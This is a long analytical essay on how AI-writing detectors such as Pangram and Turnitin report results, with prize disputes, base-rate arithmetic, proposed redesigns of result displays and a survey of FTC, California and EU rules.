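A screenshot offered as evidence about one detector can come from another. In October 2026, after the Spanish newspaper El País reported that Pangram had attributed a prizewinning novel to AI, several writers shared images of a detector flagging the first page of *Frankenstein* and the US Constitution. The images went viral as proof that Pangram doesn't work, but they came from a different tool, TextGuard, as Tipismana Urbano (2026) points out in *The Part About the Machines*. According to an investigation by the news agency AFP, TextGuard mislabels human text so that it can charge people to "humanize" it. Screenshots are also easy to alter. Whitcomb (2026) recounts in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, publicly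 asked one critic why he had photoshopped a results page, and that the critic's post has since disappeared.

A link to the report is harder to fake. deBoer linked to both of his contradictory reports, so anyone could see that one covered about 300 words and the other covered the whole essay.

Detectors also change over time. Pangram went from version 3.3 to 4.1 between May and November 2026, and Turnitin replaced its English model in October. If a student appeals in November against a flag from September, a panel that runs the essay again may be using a different version of the detector. A second flag would add only a little evidence, since the two versions probably make many of the same errors. A "Human" result would be hard to interpret without knowing which version is more accurate on that kind of writing.

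### Accused students

In 2023 the Washington Post tested Turnitin's new AI detector with help from Lucy Goetz, a student at Concord High School. The detector wrongly flagged an essay she had written herself, according to the Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*. Goetz faced no accusation because everyone involved knew it was a test and that she had written the essay. A classmate who got the same result on ordinary homework could only have denied using AI.

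A denial is weak evidence because students who used AI have reason to deny it too, and it gets weaker the fewer of them confess. In the earlier example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flagged 520 of a school's essays, and AI had written 425 of them. All 95 honest students will deny using AI. If half of the other 425 confess, a student who denies it has a 69% chance of having used AI, down from 82%. If one in ten confesses, the chance is still 80%. A school that punishes confession as harshly as a proven offence gives students who used AI less reason to confess, which makes honest students harder to believe.

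Some denials may also be sincere but wrong under the school's rules. A student who rewrote a chatbot's draft line by line might well consider the result her own work. A June 2026 study in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity*, described in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), tested four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most consistently accurate, identified AI use in 37 of the 40 papers in which a person had rewritten AI text.

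There is better evidence of how accusations feel than of how often they are false. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026) collected 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in schools from December 2022 to December 2024 and had GPT-4 label them. Posts that mentioned detectors were 13 percentage points more likely to express negative emotion, and the gap was 19 points in student communities. Only 204 posts came from those communities, and two human coders agreed only moderately on what counted as negative emotion. The posts can't show how many accused students were innocent, since a guilty student who gets caught can also be anxious or angry. Gaba and De Cristofaro conclude that schools should assess how students produce their work rather than rely mainly on detection.

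Teachers may also doubt a result that clears a student. In The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, a New York City high school teacher said he didn't believe Pangram's 100% human ratings for some of his students' papers, partly because some of those students had cheated with AI before. He may well be right. The Atlantic's reporter ran articles written by ChatGPT and Claude through a humanizer called Walter Writes AI, and Pangram labelled every one human.

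Spero pointed the reporter to a test in which Pangram missed about one AI text in 70. If AI wrote 30% of a class's essays and that rate held, fewer than 1% of the essays with a "Human" verdict would be AI-written. But if a student uses a humanizer that always works, the verdict is uninformative, because the detector would label the student's AI-written essays "Human" too. The teacher read the display correctly and compared it with what he knew of his students, but he still had only circumstantial evidence. If he accused a student, the student would either fail or be cleared and resent the accusation.

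### A prizewinning story

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that Pangram flagged almost the entire story as AI-generated. The exception was an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). Verse differs from prose whoever wrote the prose, so this exception doesn't show that Pangram was precise.

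Other outlets stated the result more firmly when they repeated it. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) dropped Vara's "almost" and reported that the software had "shown" the work to be entirely AI-generated. This wording makes Pangram's estimate sound like an established fact.

Kundizeza denied using AI, and the prize's board opened a review on the day the article appeared. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, and the reviewers interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. The board reports on the Caine Prize's *Press* page that there were four Word documents, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing from April to June 2025. The reviewers found no evidence of generative AI. The award stood, and the board added that detection tools alone are "not a reliable basis for determining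 authorship". NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) later gave the total as 27 hours, omitting "up to".

The Atlantic defended itself in a statement quoted by NPR. Pangram had rated the story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human, so the magazine thought it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right. The comparison is sensible but weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that wrongly flagged 11% of Caine Prize stories would still have about a 5% chance of clearing 25 in a row. The larger tests of Pangram are much stronger evidence, provided that their error rates hold for this kind of fiction.

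That proviso matters a great deal once a writer produces drafts. The table shows the chance that AI wrote a flagged story, assuming that AI wrote 5% of the stories checked, that the detector catches nearly all of those, and that convincing drafts are 20 times as common among people who wrote their own work as among those who didn't (the same invented figure as before). The results are illustrative and are not estimates for any particular story.

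| False positive rate on stories like this one | After the flag | After the flag and the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 21% |

After seeing the drafts, a person who trusts the company's general error rate would still believe the flag, while a person who suspects that the detector does worse on this sort of prose would believe the writer. Both could be reasoning correctly, because they disagree about the error rate for contemporary African literary fiction, which the published tests hardly measure. The nearest figure comes from a blogger called Cremieux, whose results Whitcomb reports. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024, while its flags on newer articles rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. This counts strongly against the idea that Pangram mistakes careful African English for AI. But no flags in 150 articles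 is compatible with an error rate of up to 2%, and the articles aren't short stories.

Drafts also vary in strength as evidence. Hours of editing show that someone worked on a document, but a person revising AI text would also do that. Drafts that show sentences taking shape would be much stronger evidence. The board published the number of drafts and the hours of editing but not how the text changed between drafts, so outsiders can't judge how much weight to give the evidence.

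If the board is right, the detector was wrong, but Vara didn't misread its display. She correctly reported the figure as a share of the text. The problem was that the article was published before the allegation could be tested. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, told the BBC that she heard of the allegation on a Friday and the article came out on the Sunday. The review took a month. Kundizeza told NPR that for some people a shadow will always remain over his work. For 2027, the prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers and will publish a process for handling concerns.

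Other prizes reached different outcomes in the same year. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes how Pangram found at least some AI use in three winning stories from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize's whole archive since 2012. The Commonwealth Foundation cleared the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, who wrote one of the three, after its own review. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist after investigating, though Orélien denies using AI. The facts may have differed, but none of these organisers published enough for a reader to check.

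### A novel at 99%

The argument over *Frankenstein* screenshots began with *Donde el agua trabaja*, a novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas that had won a €20,000 prize from the Mexican publisher Almadía. El País reported on 23 October that Pangram attributed 99% of the novel to AI. Four days later, the newspaper published *Can one AI tell if another has written a novel?* (Pérez Colomé and Llaneras, 2026), which explained, as few newspapers do, that the 99% was a share of the text and not a probability.

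Reading "99% AI" as "99% certain" is a mistake, but it makes little practical difference for the novel, because a detector that labels nearly all of 25,000 words as AI has about as much evidence as a text can provide. The mistake matters more for the other results, which Tipismana Urbano lists.

| Text by Silva Rojas | Share that Pangram attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| The novel | 99% |
| Answers in an interview | 97% |
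| An essay about his writing process | 80% |
| An Instagram post denying AI use | 84% |

These scores aren't probabilities, so they don't show that Pangram was less sure about the essay than about the novel. The essay may contain both human and AI sentences that Pangram labelled just as confidently. The four flags also aren't four separate pieces of evidence about the novel, since a prose style that sets off the detector would set it off every time. A writer might also use a chatbot to polish interview answers and still write his own fiction.

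On 6 November Almadía upheld the award after examining what it called materials provided by the author. It didn't specify them, so its decision is even harder to assess than the Caine Prize's. Tipismana Urbano, who has spent years reporting on AI and whose family comes from the regions where the novel is set, finds it hard to believe that AI played no part. She bases this on her reading of the book as well as the score. It remains unsettled whether the detector erred, but El País explained the score correctly.

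She also responds to the defenders who published AI texts that Pangram had labelled human and concluded that it couldn't be trusted. Those errors don't show how often Pangram labels human writing as AI, which was the question in Silva Rojas's case.

### Pangram's record and its critics

There is strong evidence for taking Pangram's flags seriously. Pérez Colomé and Llaneras cite at least seven independent evaluations with false positive rates between 0% and 0.2%. They also report that Steven Mollmann, a literature professor, had compiled 17 studies with 49 false positives among 36,282 human texts, a rate of 0.14%. *How much AI is in Spain's bestselling books?* (Llaneras and Pérez Colomé, 2026), a separate analysis of 175 popular titles, found no trace of AI in the books from 2019 but found that AI had mostly written one in three of the current self-published bestsellers. If Pangram mistook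 ordinary popular prose for AI writing, it should have flagged the 2019 books too.

Pangram calls 98% accuracy "egregiously bad" for this purpose, because one wrong result in every 50 documents would put any single prediction in doubt. By that standard, most of the detectors people have complained about since 2022 deserved the complaints. Spero told CJR for *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) that those detectors' failures make people reluctant to believe in his detector.

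Even so, Mollmann's rate of 0.14%, about one text in 740, is fifteen times the 0.0090% that Pangram reports for version 4.1 in English. Tipismana Urbano writes that outside observers have validated the company's range, citing Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas. Both tested versions older than 4, on samples too small to confirm a rate of one in 11,000. Older versions and harder kinds of text probably explain the gap between Mollmann's rate and Pangram's. At either rate, most flags will be right wherever AI use is common, but one in 740 would produce quite a few false accusations among the tens of thousands of writers whom editors and readers now check.

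In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to Pangram's evidence. The company's web page on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reports only how many AI texts the detector caught or missed (it labelled 998 of 1,000 fully AI), and its page on student essays reports only false positives (none in 25,996). A detector can easily avoid one kind of error if it ignores the other, so a buyer needs both figures from the same setting. Bender also finds the perfect score suspicious, because perfect results often mean that test data has leaked into training. That is a fair worry about a public collection of essays, but it applies much less to the undigitised books that the romance moderator scanned, where Pangram again made no errors on the authors' own words.

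Her best point concerns a Pangram article headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence is that Pangram flagged the prizewinning stories. Using those flags to prove that Pangram is accurate would be circular. The article is also weak as news about the named writers because, as with the press coverage, no one had yet looked at a draft.

Race is an issue in all of these disputes. NPR notes that every author accused in the year's prize scandals was nonwhite, and Wakatama calls it racism. Kejera argues that detectors are biased against "non-standard" English, relying on the 2023 Stanford research, which predates Pangram. NPR adds that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native writing. Even a detector that treats every text equally can do unequal harm if people choose whom to check. Checking a prize's whole archive, as people did with the Caine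 and Commonwealth winners, removes that choice within the prize but doesn't explain why those prizes came under scrutiny and others didn't.

### Phrases as proof

Accusers and the accused both tend to argue about particular words. In a Washington Post interactive from August 2026, swapping phrases in a text changes its score. Readers could easily misread this as showing that the phrases were the evidence and that a writer who avoids them is safe.

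Pangram marks phrases that appear much more often in AI text than in human text, but its *Can you avoid AI detection through editing* explains that the software finds these phrases after making its prediction and doesn't use them to make it. When the company changed a few of them in a sample, the detector still showed 99.9%. This doesn't contradict the Post, because any edit gives a detector a new text to score, and enough edits may change the result on any product. A student who rewrites a flagged essay and presents a new "Human" verdict has therefore shown nothing about who wrote the original.

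The ghostwriter Sally McGraw changed how she writes after a prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. She told NPR that she now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping to seem human. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, so changing one punctuation mark is unlikely to help. The client said that the flags were not the deciding factor and that she chose another writer for experience and fit. Outsiders can't tell whether the detectors were wrong, and McGraw didn't dispute the result because she thought the job was too minor to argue over.

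Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in 2023 because the magazine was receiving so many AI-generated stories. He thinks some detectors could help editors who check the findings, but he told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". Good stories are often rejected, and a mistaken rejection loses the writer one sale, but a false accusation can also damage the writer's reputation with other editors.

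### A photograph from a war

People have used image detector results to dismiss real evidence. In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government posted photographs of what it said were babies killed in the attack. Users on X responded with a screenshot from AI or Not, a free image detector, which had labelled one of the photographs AI-generated. The technology site 404 Media asked Hany Farid, an expert in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, to examine the photograph, and he found no sign of AI.

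The detector was wrong, and the people who shared its verdict treated it as a finding about the event. The screenshot also showed the result without the original file. Social networks shrink and recompress pictures, which can remove the fine detail that image detectors rely on, so a result for a copy may not hold for the original photograph.

Base rates make such flags even weaker evidence in breaking news. If 5% of the pictures in circulation are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of real ones, half of the pictures it flags will be real. An editor can call the photographer or ask for the original file before deciding, but most people who see a screenshot of the result can't, and many will already have taken a side.

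## Displays that inform users better

Some of these disputes began with a detector error, which no display can fix. Others got worse because people saw only a number or label. Detector makers and researchers have tried several ways to make results harder to misread. Most of the evidence for these approaches comes from forecasts, medical tests and other software, and each approach has a drawback.

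### Declining to give a result

A detector can abstain, or give no result, when its evidence is weak. Pangram and Turnitin both do this with very short texts. Turnitin launched its AI indicator in April 2023 with a minimum of 150 words, and raised it to 300 about seven weeks later because accuracy improved with slightly longer texts.

In the same update, Turnitin (2023) changed how it showed small percentages. The detector was behaving differently on customers' papers than it had in the lab, so the company ran it on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT's release. False positives were more common when the detector labelled less than 20% of a paper as AI. Turnitin hadn't found the cause, but part of it is probably that a low false score takes fewer mistakes. In a 50-sentence essay, four mislabelled sentences produce a score of 8%, while a false score of 20% takes ten.

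Turnitin at first showed percentages under 20 with a warning asterisk. It had considered hiding them, but teachers consistently disliked the idea because it would take away information and their chance to use their own judgement. On 8 July 2024 the company hid these percentages and the highlights anyway, according to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*.

A teacher who sees an asterisk still knows that the detector labelled something, because a paper with nothing labelled shows 0%. A suspicious teacher may make more of the asterisk than she would have made of a printed 4%. One sentence can also change the display sharply at the cut-off. A 50-sentence essay with nine labelled sentences shows an asterisk and no highlighting, but a tenth labelled sentence changes this to "20%" and ten highlighted sentences. The asterisk protects honest students, but a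 student who has a chatbot write one paragraph in ten will usually get it too.

Turnitin withholds its score based on the share of the text it flags as AI-written. A detector could instead withhold its answer whenever its confidence is low. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, tested this approach on a different kind of classifier, one that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Shroff ran it on 5,000 Yelp reviews and withheld its answer whenever its confidence was under 0.6. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

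| | Reviews | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 5,000 | 4,110 (82.2%) | 890 |
| Answer given | 4,300 | 3,821 (88.9%) | 479 |
| Answer withheld | 700 | 289 (41.3%) | 411 |

The program withheld its answer in 14% of cases, which avoided 46% of its mistakes but lost 289 right answers. Its accuracy on the withheld reviews was 41.3%, worse than a coin toss would have done, since every review was either positive or negative. Shroff calls this barely above chance because the program has three possible labels. Shroff chose the 0.6 cut-off using the same 5,000 reviews, which may make the result look better than it is.

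Withholding low-confidence verdicts helps only when a detector's mistakes have low confidence. Text detectors often give extreme scores to unusual texts too, so some of their worst mistakes would still be shown, as Pangram's high-confidence verdict on deBoer's 300 words would have been. Abstention suits scores in the middle of the scale. GPTZero advises users to treat its "uncertain" results as no clear signal, but still prints a verdict beside the word. It could omit the verdict so that users couldn't paste it into an email.

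### A threshold that limits false accusations

Conformal prediction is a method for setting a threshold so that the false positive rate stays under a chosen limit, whatever the detector's scores mean. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, describe their work as the first to apply it to AI-written text. It works like this:

1. Choose the highest false positive rate you will accept, α.
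2. Collect *n* texts that people certainly wrote, and score them.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Flag a new text only if it scores above that.

Suppose a school has 999 old student essays and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. Then *k* is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If an honest student's new essay comes from the same population as the old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time.

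The argument depends only on the ranking, so it holds for a badly calibrated detector and even for a useless one. Under a 1% limit, a useless detector flags about 1% of AI texts and human texts alike. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 human texts, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

The 1% is also an average across many schools using this method. If a school has just 99 old essays, its threshold is the highest score among them, which could be low by luck. About one in seven such schools would have a true rate above 2% without knowing it.

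Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on four collections, setting thresholds with 5,000 human texts and trying them on 2,500 other human texts and 2,500 AI texts. A single threshold kept false positives low but missed most of the AI texts. Scores rose with length, so short AI texts rarely reached a threshold based on long human ones. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths caught some of the texts that the single threshold had missed. The older, free detectors they used still missed more AI texts when the limit on false positives was strict. On one collection, Binoculars with these separate thresholds caught about 83% of AI texts when the limit was 20% and about 63% when it was 0.5%.

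The limit holds only if new texts come from the same population as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from the same collection, which a school can't do. Without that match, a detector can flag far more texts than intended. The open detector that Visokay and colleagues tested flagged 28.5% of old bilingual web pages at a threshold meant to flag 1%. A school could use its own students' essays from before November 2022, which would be far better than a vendor's benchmark. But assignments and students change, and nothing on the screen would show that the limit no longer held.

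A conformal result could also be displayed as a count instead of a percentage, such as "4 of 999 essays that students wrote before 2022 scored higher than this one." This is easy to understand and true whatever the base rate. Some readers will still make the romance moderator's mistake and take it to mean that the student has a 0.4% chance of being innocent.

### Words in place of numbers

In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that displayed no numbers. It gave each text one of five verdicts: very unlikely, unlikely, unclear, possibly or likely AI-generated (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, according to a note on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The wording wasn't the cause, so the withdrawal isn't evidence against verbal displays in general.

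The classifier does show that a cautiously worded label can mislead, though. OpenAI set the threshold so that "likely AI-written" appeared only when the classifier's confidence was very high. On OpenAI's own test set of difficult English texts, the label was applied to 26% of the AI texts and 9% of the human ones, so it multiplied the odds of AI authorship by 26 ÷ 9, or about 2.9. If AI wrote 5% of a teacher's essays, an essay with this label had only about a 13% chance of being AI-written. "Likely" would have been literally true only if AI had written more than about 26% of the essays.

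People also disagree about what such words mean. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave the classic example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

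Readers can misinterpret a term even when it has an official definition. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, assigns a range to each of its probability terms, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked members of the public what probabilities sentences from its reports conveyed, and their answers were much closer to 50% than the definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. Printing the range next to the word in the sentence brought their answers closer to the definitions.

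OpenAI's five bands also ranked "possibly" above "unclear", though many people would use those two words for the same thing. Words have one advantage over a percentage, since nobody will read "likely" as a share of the essay. The IPCC experiment supports keeping the word and putting the number beside it. GPTZero already publishes an error rate for each of its confidence words on a help page. It could also print the rate on the result itself, where the teacher will see it, as in "highly confident (wrong fewer than 2 times in 100)".

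### Counts in place of percentages

Natural frequencies are counts of cases in which the base rate is already included. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people two versions of problems like those that users of detectors get wrong. In the percentage version of one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false alarm. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 healthy women.

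In both versions, the reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. With counts, the answer is 8 out of 8 + 95, or about 8%, but with percentages the reader needs Bayes' rule. Across the problems, people reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. A later meta-analysis of 35 studies (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) found lower figures, about 4% and 24%. So counts help a great deal, but even with counts about three quarters of people get the answer wrong.

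A detector could also do the arithmetic for its users. For the detector with a 1% false positive rate in a school where AI wrote 5% of the essays, the display could read "Of 100 essays flagged like this one, about 18 were the student's own work." Nobody seems to have tested such a line on teachers. Reading it is much easier than solving the mammogram problem, so teachers should do better with it, but that is a guess.

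Switching to counts isn't enough on its own. A display could show that 1 of every 100 human essays is flagged, but a teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know how many of every 100 flagged essays are human-written. Turnitin seems to have blurred this distinction with its 4% figure.

The drawback is that "about 18 of 100" sounds like a count. In most schools nobody has counted, and the figure comes from an assumed base rate. This is the figure's most important assumption, and a display that shows the figure alone hides it.

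### Results under several base rates

A display can show the result under more than one assumption. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that catches students who copy a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice questions with pictures. The researchers add faint changes to each picture that a student would ignore but that push the chatbot toward one particular wrong answer. A student who copies the chatbot through a whole assignment reproduces a string of odd mistakes that few people would make on their own.

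The test compares how probable a student's answers would be if they had copied and if they had worked honestly. For a 20-question assignment, Braun and colleagues set the threshold to catch at least 95% of copying students. They then calculated the chance that a flagged student had copied, assuming that 1% or 5% of students do. They considered those rates cautious because a 2026 study in *Science* had measured misconduct at about 9% of students who use generative AI.

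| Assumption about honest students | Honest students flagged | Chance of copying if 1% copy | Chance of copying if 5% copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate for each question | at most 0.07% | at least 93.0% | at least 98.6% |
| Honest students pick the planted answer half the time | about 2% | at least 32% | at least 71% |

The two columns of chances differ by less than six points in the first row, so a school that trusts those estimates hardly needs to know its base rate. The chances differ far more between rows. The second assumption is deliberately harsh, because few planted answers would tempt half a class, but the researchers' estimates rest on five people's judgement of how often students would make each mistake. The approach works only on questions with pictures that can steer the assistant. The system also did badly on some assistants it wasn't built for, and with GPT-5.4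 it would have flagged about a quarter of honest students.

A text detector could present its results the same way. The table uses the detector that catches 85% of AI essays and adds a column showing the results if its false positive rate on this school's essays is 3% instead of the advertised 1%.

| If AI wrote this share of the essays | Human essays per 100 flags, at a 1% rate | Human essays per 100 flags, at a 3% rate |
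|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 78 |
| 5% | 18 | 40 |
| 20% | 4 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |

Eight numbers are a lot for a teacher to interpret while marking essays. A slider for the base rate would be simpler, but the result would depend on the user's setting, and a teacher already sure of a student's guilt could set it to 50%. A vendor could instead show only how many times a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written, which is 85 in this case. That number doesn't depend on the base rate, and forensic laboratories often report DNA matches in a similar form. But users would probably read "85" beside the word "AI" as 85%.

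### One result card, rewritten

Most of these remedies can fit on one card. Suppose a detector with the same 1% and 85% rates checks an essay and displays "AI DETECTED" in capitals, "92%" in a red gauge, "High confidence", red highlighting over most of the page, and "98% accurate" at the bottom. Both percentages are accurate. The detector labelled 46 of the 50 sentences it checked as AI, which gives the 92%, and it was right 98% of the time on some test set.

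| Original card | Rewritten card |
|---|---|
| AI DETECTED | Flagged: this essay resembles AI writing. |
| 92% | The detector labelled 46 of 50 sentences as AI. |
| (nothing) | Checked: 810 words. Not checked: the reference list and one table. |
| High confidence | If AI wrote 5 of every 100 essays you check, about 18 of every 100 flags are on students' own work. If it wrote 30 of every 100, about 3 are. |
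| Red highlighting | Grey shading marks the sentences labelled AI. It is least reliable where it starts and stops. |
| 98% accurate | Tested on 5,000 English university essays from before 2022 (50 flagged) and 1,000 AI essays (850 flagged). |
| (nothing) | Version 4.1, 5 December 2026. Full report: link. |
| (nothing) | This result takes no account of drafts, editing history or anything the student has said. |

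The new first line describes what the detector did, while "AI detected" presents the detector's guess as a discovery, much as the BBC did with "shown" in the Caine Prize story.

Written as "46 of 50 sentences", the share in the second line no longer looks like a probability, even when someone copies it into an email. The text's length has its own line because 46 of 50 sentences is much better evidence than 3 of 3, although both would fill or nearly fill the gauge.

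The confidence line is the longest, and it omits the word "high". A detector with calibrated confidence levels could keep the word and print different counts for each level. A company that can't say how often "high" is wrong, such as Pangram, has no counts to print and should probably leave the word off.

The highlights are grey instead of red because, in Du and colleagues' experiment, an identical paper received lower marks when it had red sentences. Grey highlights may also lower marks somewhat, but nobody has tested this. The test line replaces a single accuracy figure with two error counts and the kind of text they came from, so a poetry teacher can see that the counts don't come from poems.

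A good card also has to show when the evidence is strong. For a better detector, with the same catch rate but a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the confidence line would read "about 1 of every 450 flags is on a student's own work", even if AI wrote only 5% of the essays.

The card's length is a drawback. A teacher with 120 essays won't read eight lines for each, and a screenshot can cut off everything after the first line. These are reasons to put the least misleading lines at the top and show the rest only for flagged essays.

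### What the rules require

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a misleading-advertising case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over its AI text detector. Workado had advertised the detector as over 98% accurate on all types of AI text, according to a summary of the complaint in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general content, and an FTC director compared the product to a coin toss.

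That is close to literally true. If the 53% accuracy applied equally to human and AI texts, a flag would multiply the odds of AI authorship by 53 ÷ 47, or 1.13. If 5% of texts were AI-written, a flagged text would have less than a 6% chance of being AI-written. Customers who believed the advertisement would have multiplied the odds by 49 and put that chance at 72%.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Workado can't make claims about how well any AI content detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order and submit compliance reports. The order binds only Workado, though other companies can see what the FTC objects to. It covers claims about effectiveness and has no rules for the result screen. A vendor with sound evidence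 for "98% accurate" could still print that claim beside a gauge reading of 92%, and users could confuse the two.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which took effect in August 2026 after a delay, requires a company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether its own system made or altered an image, video or recording. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help a teacher check an essay. It also doesn't apply to companies that only sell detectors.

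The California tool must output any provenance data it finds, meaning information in the file about where it came from. The company must hide such data in everything its system makes, including the company's name, the system's version and the time of creation, as far as that is feasible. The law has no rules about scores, confidence or wording. A positive result hardly needs them, because "made with this system on 3 October" is not a probability. When the tool finds nothing, the picture could be a real photograph, another company's AI image, or a copy that lost its data on a social network. The law doesn't require the tool to explain this, and many people will read "no data found" as "real".

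From January 2027 the state will also require large online platforms to show users whether a picture carries provenance data and which system or camera made it. That could help in cases like the photograph from Israel, but only if the camera or AI system added the data. Makers of cameras and phones don't have to offer this feature until 2028.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make the output of their generative systems detectable as AI-made. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote, sets out how a company can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

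Signatories to the code must present detection results in a way that people can easily understand, and must indicate whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content itself) or forensic detection, which means guessing from style, as Pangram and GPTZero do. They may also show what proportion of the content is AI-made and where. The code encourages them to put such details in a separate tier to avoid confusing ordinary users. Its standard for success is whether people understand the results, and it suggests but doesn't require testing this on panels of users.

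The code doesn't call for confidence scores. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the first draft did, describing a free interface where users could verify content "with confidence scores". Dropping this was probably wise. A watermark check can produce a meaningful error rate, but without a rule about what the score means, each company would have chosen its own definition, as the sellers of text detectors did. Signatories still have to measure error rates on content of different lengths and kinds, but they don't have to show them to users.

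For text, the code goes further in withholding results than any commercial detector does. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable and may give misleading results, it lets a company restrict that check to verified experts, including schools, journalists and researchers. It treats forensic detection the same way, as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. That judgment seems harsh given the best detectors' results on ordinary English prose, but it is easier to defend for images or for text run through a humanizer.

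One provision requires that users be able to download a result as a digitally signed file containing a timestamp, an identifier for the tool and a hash, which is a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. Nobody could alter such a file without breaking the signature, or pass off one tool's verdict as another's, which would have settled a few arguments from the past year. Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin would not have to offer this unless they fell under the Act as providers of generative AI, but they could do so voluntarily.

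### Objections to more careful displays

Users may ignore a hedged display. OpenAI's classifier came with a long list of limitations and a warning against using it as the primary basis for a decision, and Scribbr shows its disclaimer whatever the text. A warning that appears on every result doesn't help users judge a particular one, so ignoring it is fairly rational. Hedges that vary can work, but Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment suggests that they help only if they fall on real mistakes. By this reasoning, a detector should show warnings only for short texts, unfamiliar genres and middling scores, where there is some basis for them.

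Hedging can also do harm when the detector is right. In Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, people softened an accurate system's accusations and did worse than the system alone. A card full of cautions could likewise lead a teacher to discount a correct flag, which would be unfair to students who did their own work and have to compete with those who didn't. I expect exact counts to cause less of this than vague cautions, because "1 of every 450" leaves much less room for wishful thinking than "results may not always be accurate", but no experiment has compared them.

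Vendors have reasons to prefer a decisive display. "98% accurate" sells better than a table of conditions, and Turnitin's own customers resisted when it proposed to show them less. But full disclosure hurts bad detectors far more than good ones. If 5% of texts were AI-written, an honest disclosure card for Workado's product would have had to show that humans wrote about 94 of every 100 texts it flagged, while the maker of a detector with a 1 in 10,000 error rate could advertise that figure. The makers of the best detectors would gain from a common format that let buyers compare products. They may still be reluctant, because such a card would also prompt buyers to ask how the company knows its error rate on their kind of text.

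The most serious objection is that nobody knows the base rate, so any count based on it is partly invented. This is true for a single text from a stranger, where a display can at best offer a range of assumptions. For a whole class, the software can do better, because the maximum expected number of false flags doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose a teacher submits 30 essays and a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags four. Even if every student were honest, the detector would wrongly flag 0.3 essays on average, so the card could read "4 of 30 essays flagged; expect fewer than 1 false flag in a class this size." The chance that 30 honest students would produce four or more flags is roughly 1 in 4,500.

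Turnitin already receives whole classes at once, so it could print such a line for every assignment. The last figure assumes that the mistakes are independent, and they may not be if the assignment calls for stiff, formulaic prose. The card also can't identify which flag, if any, is false, so the teacher would still have to talk to all four students.
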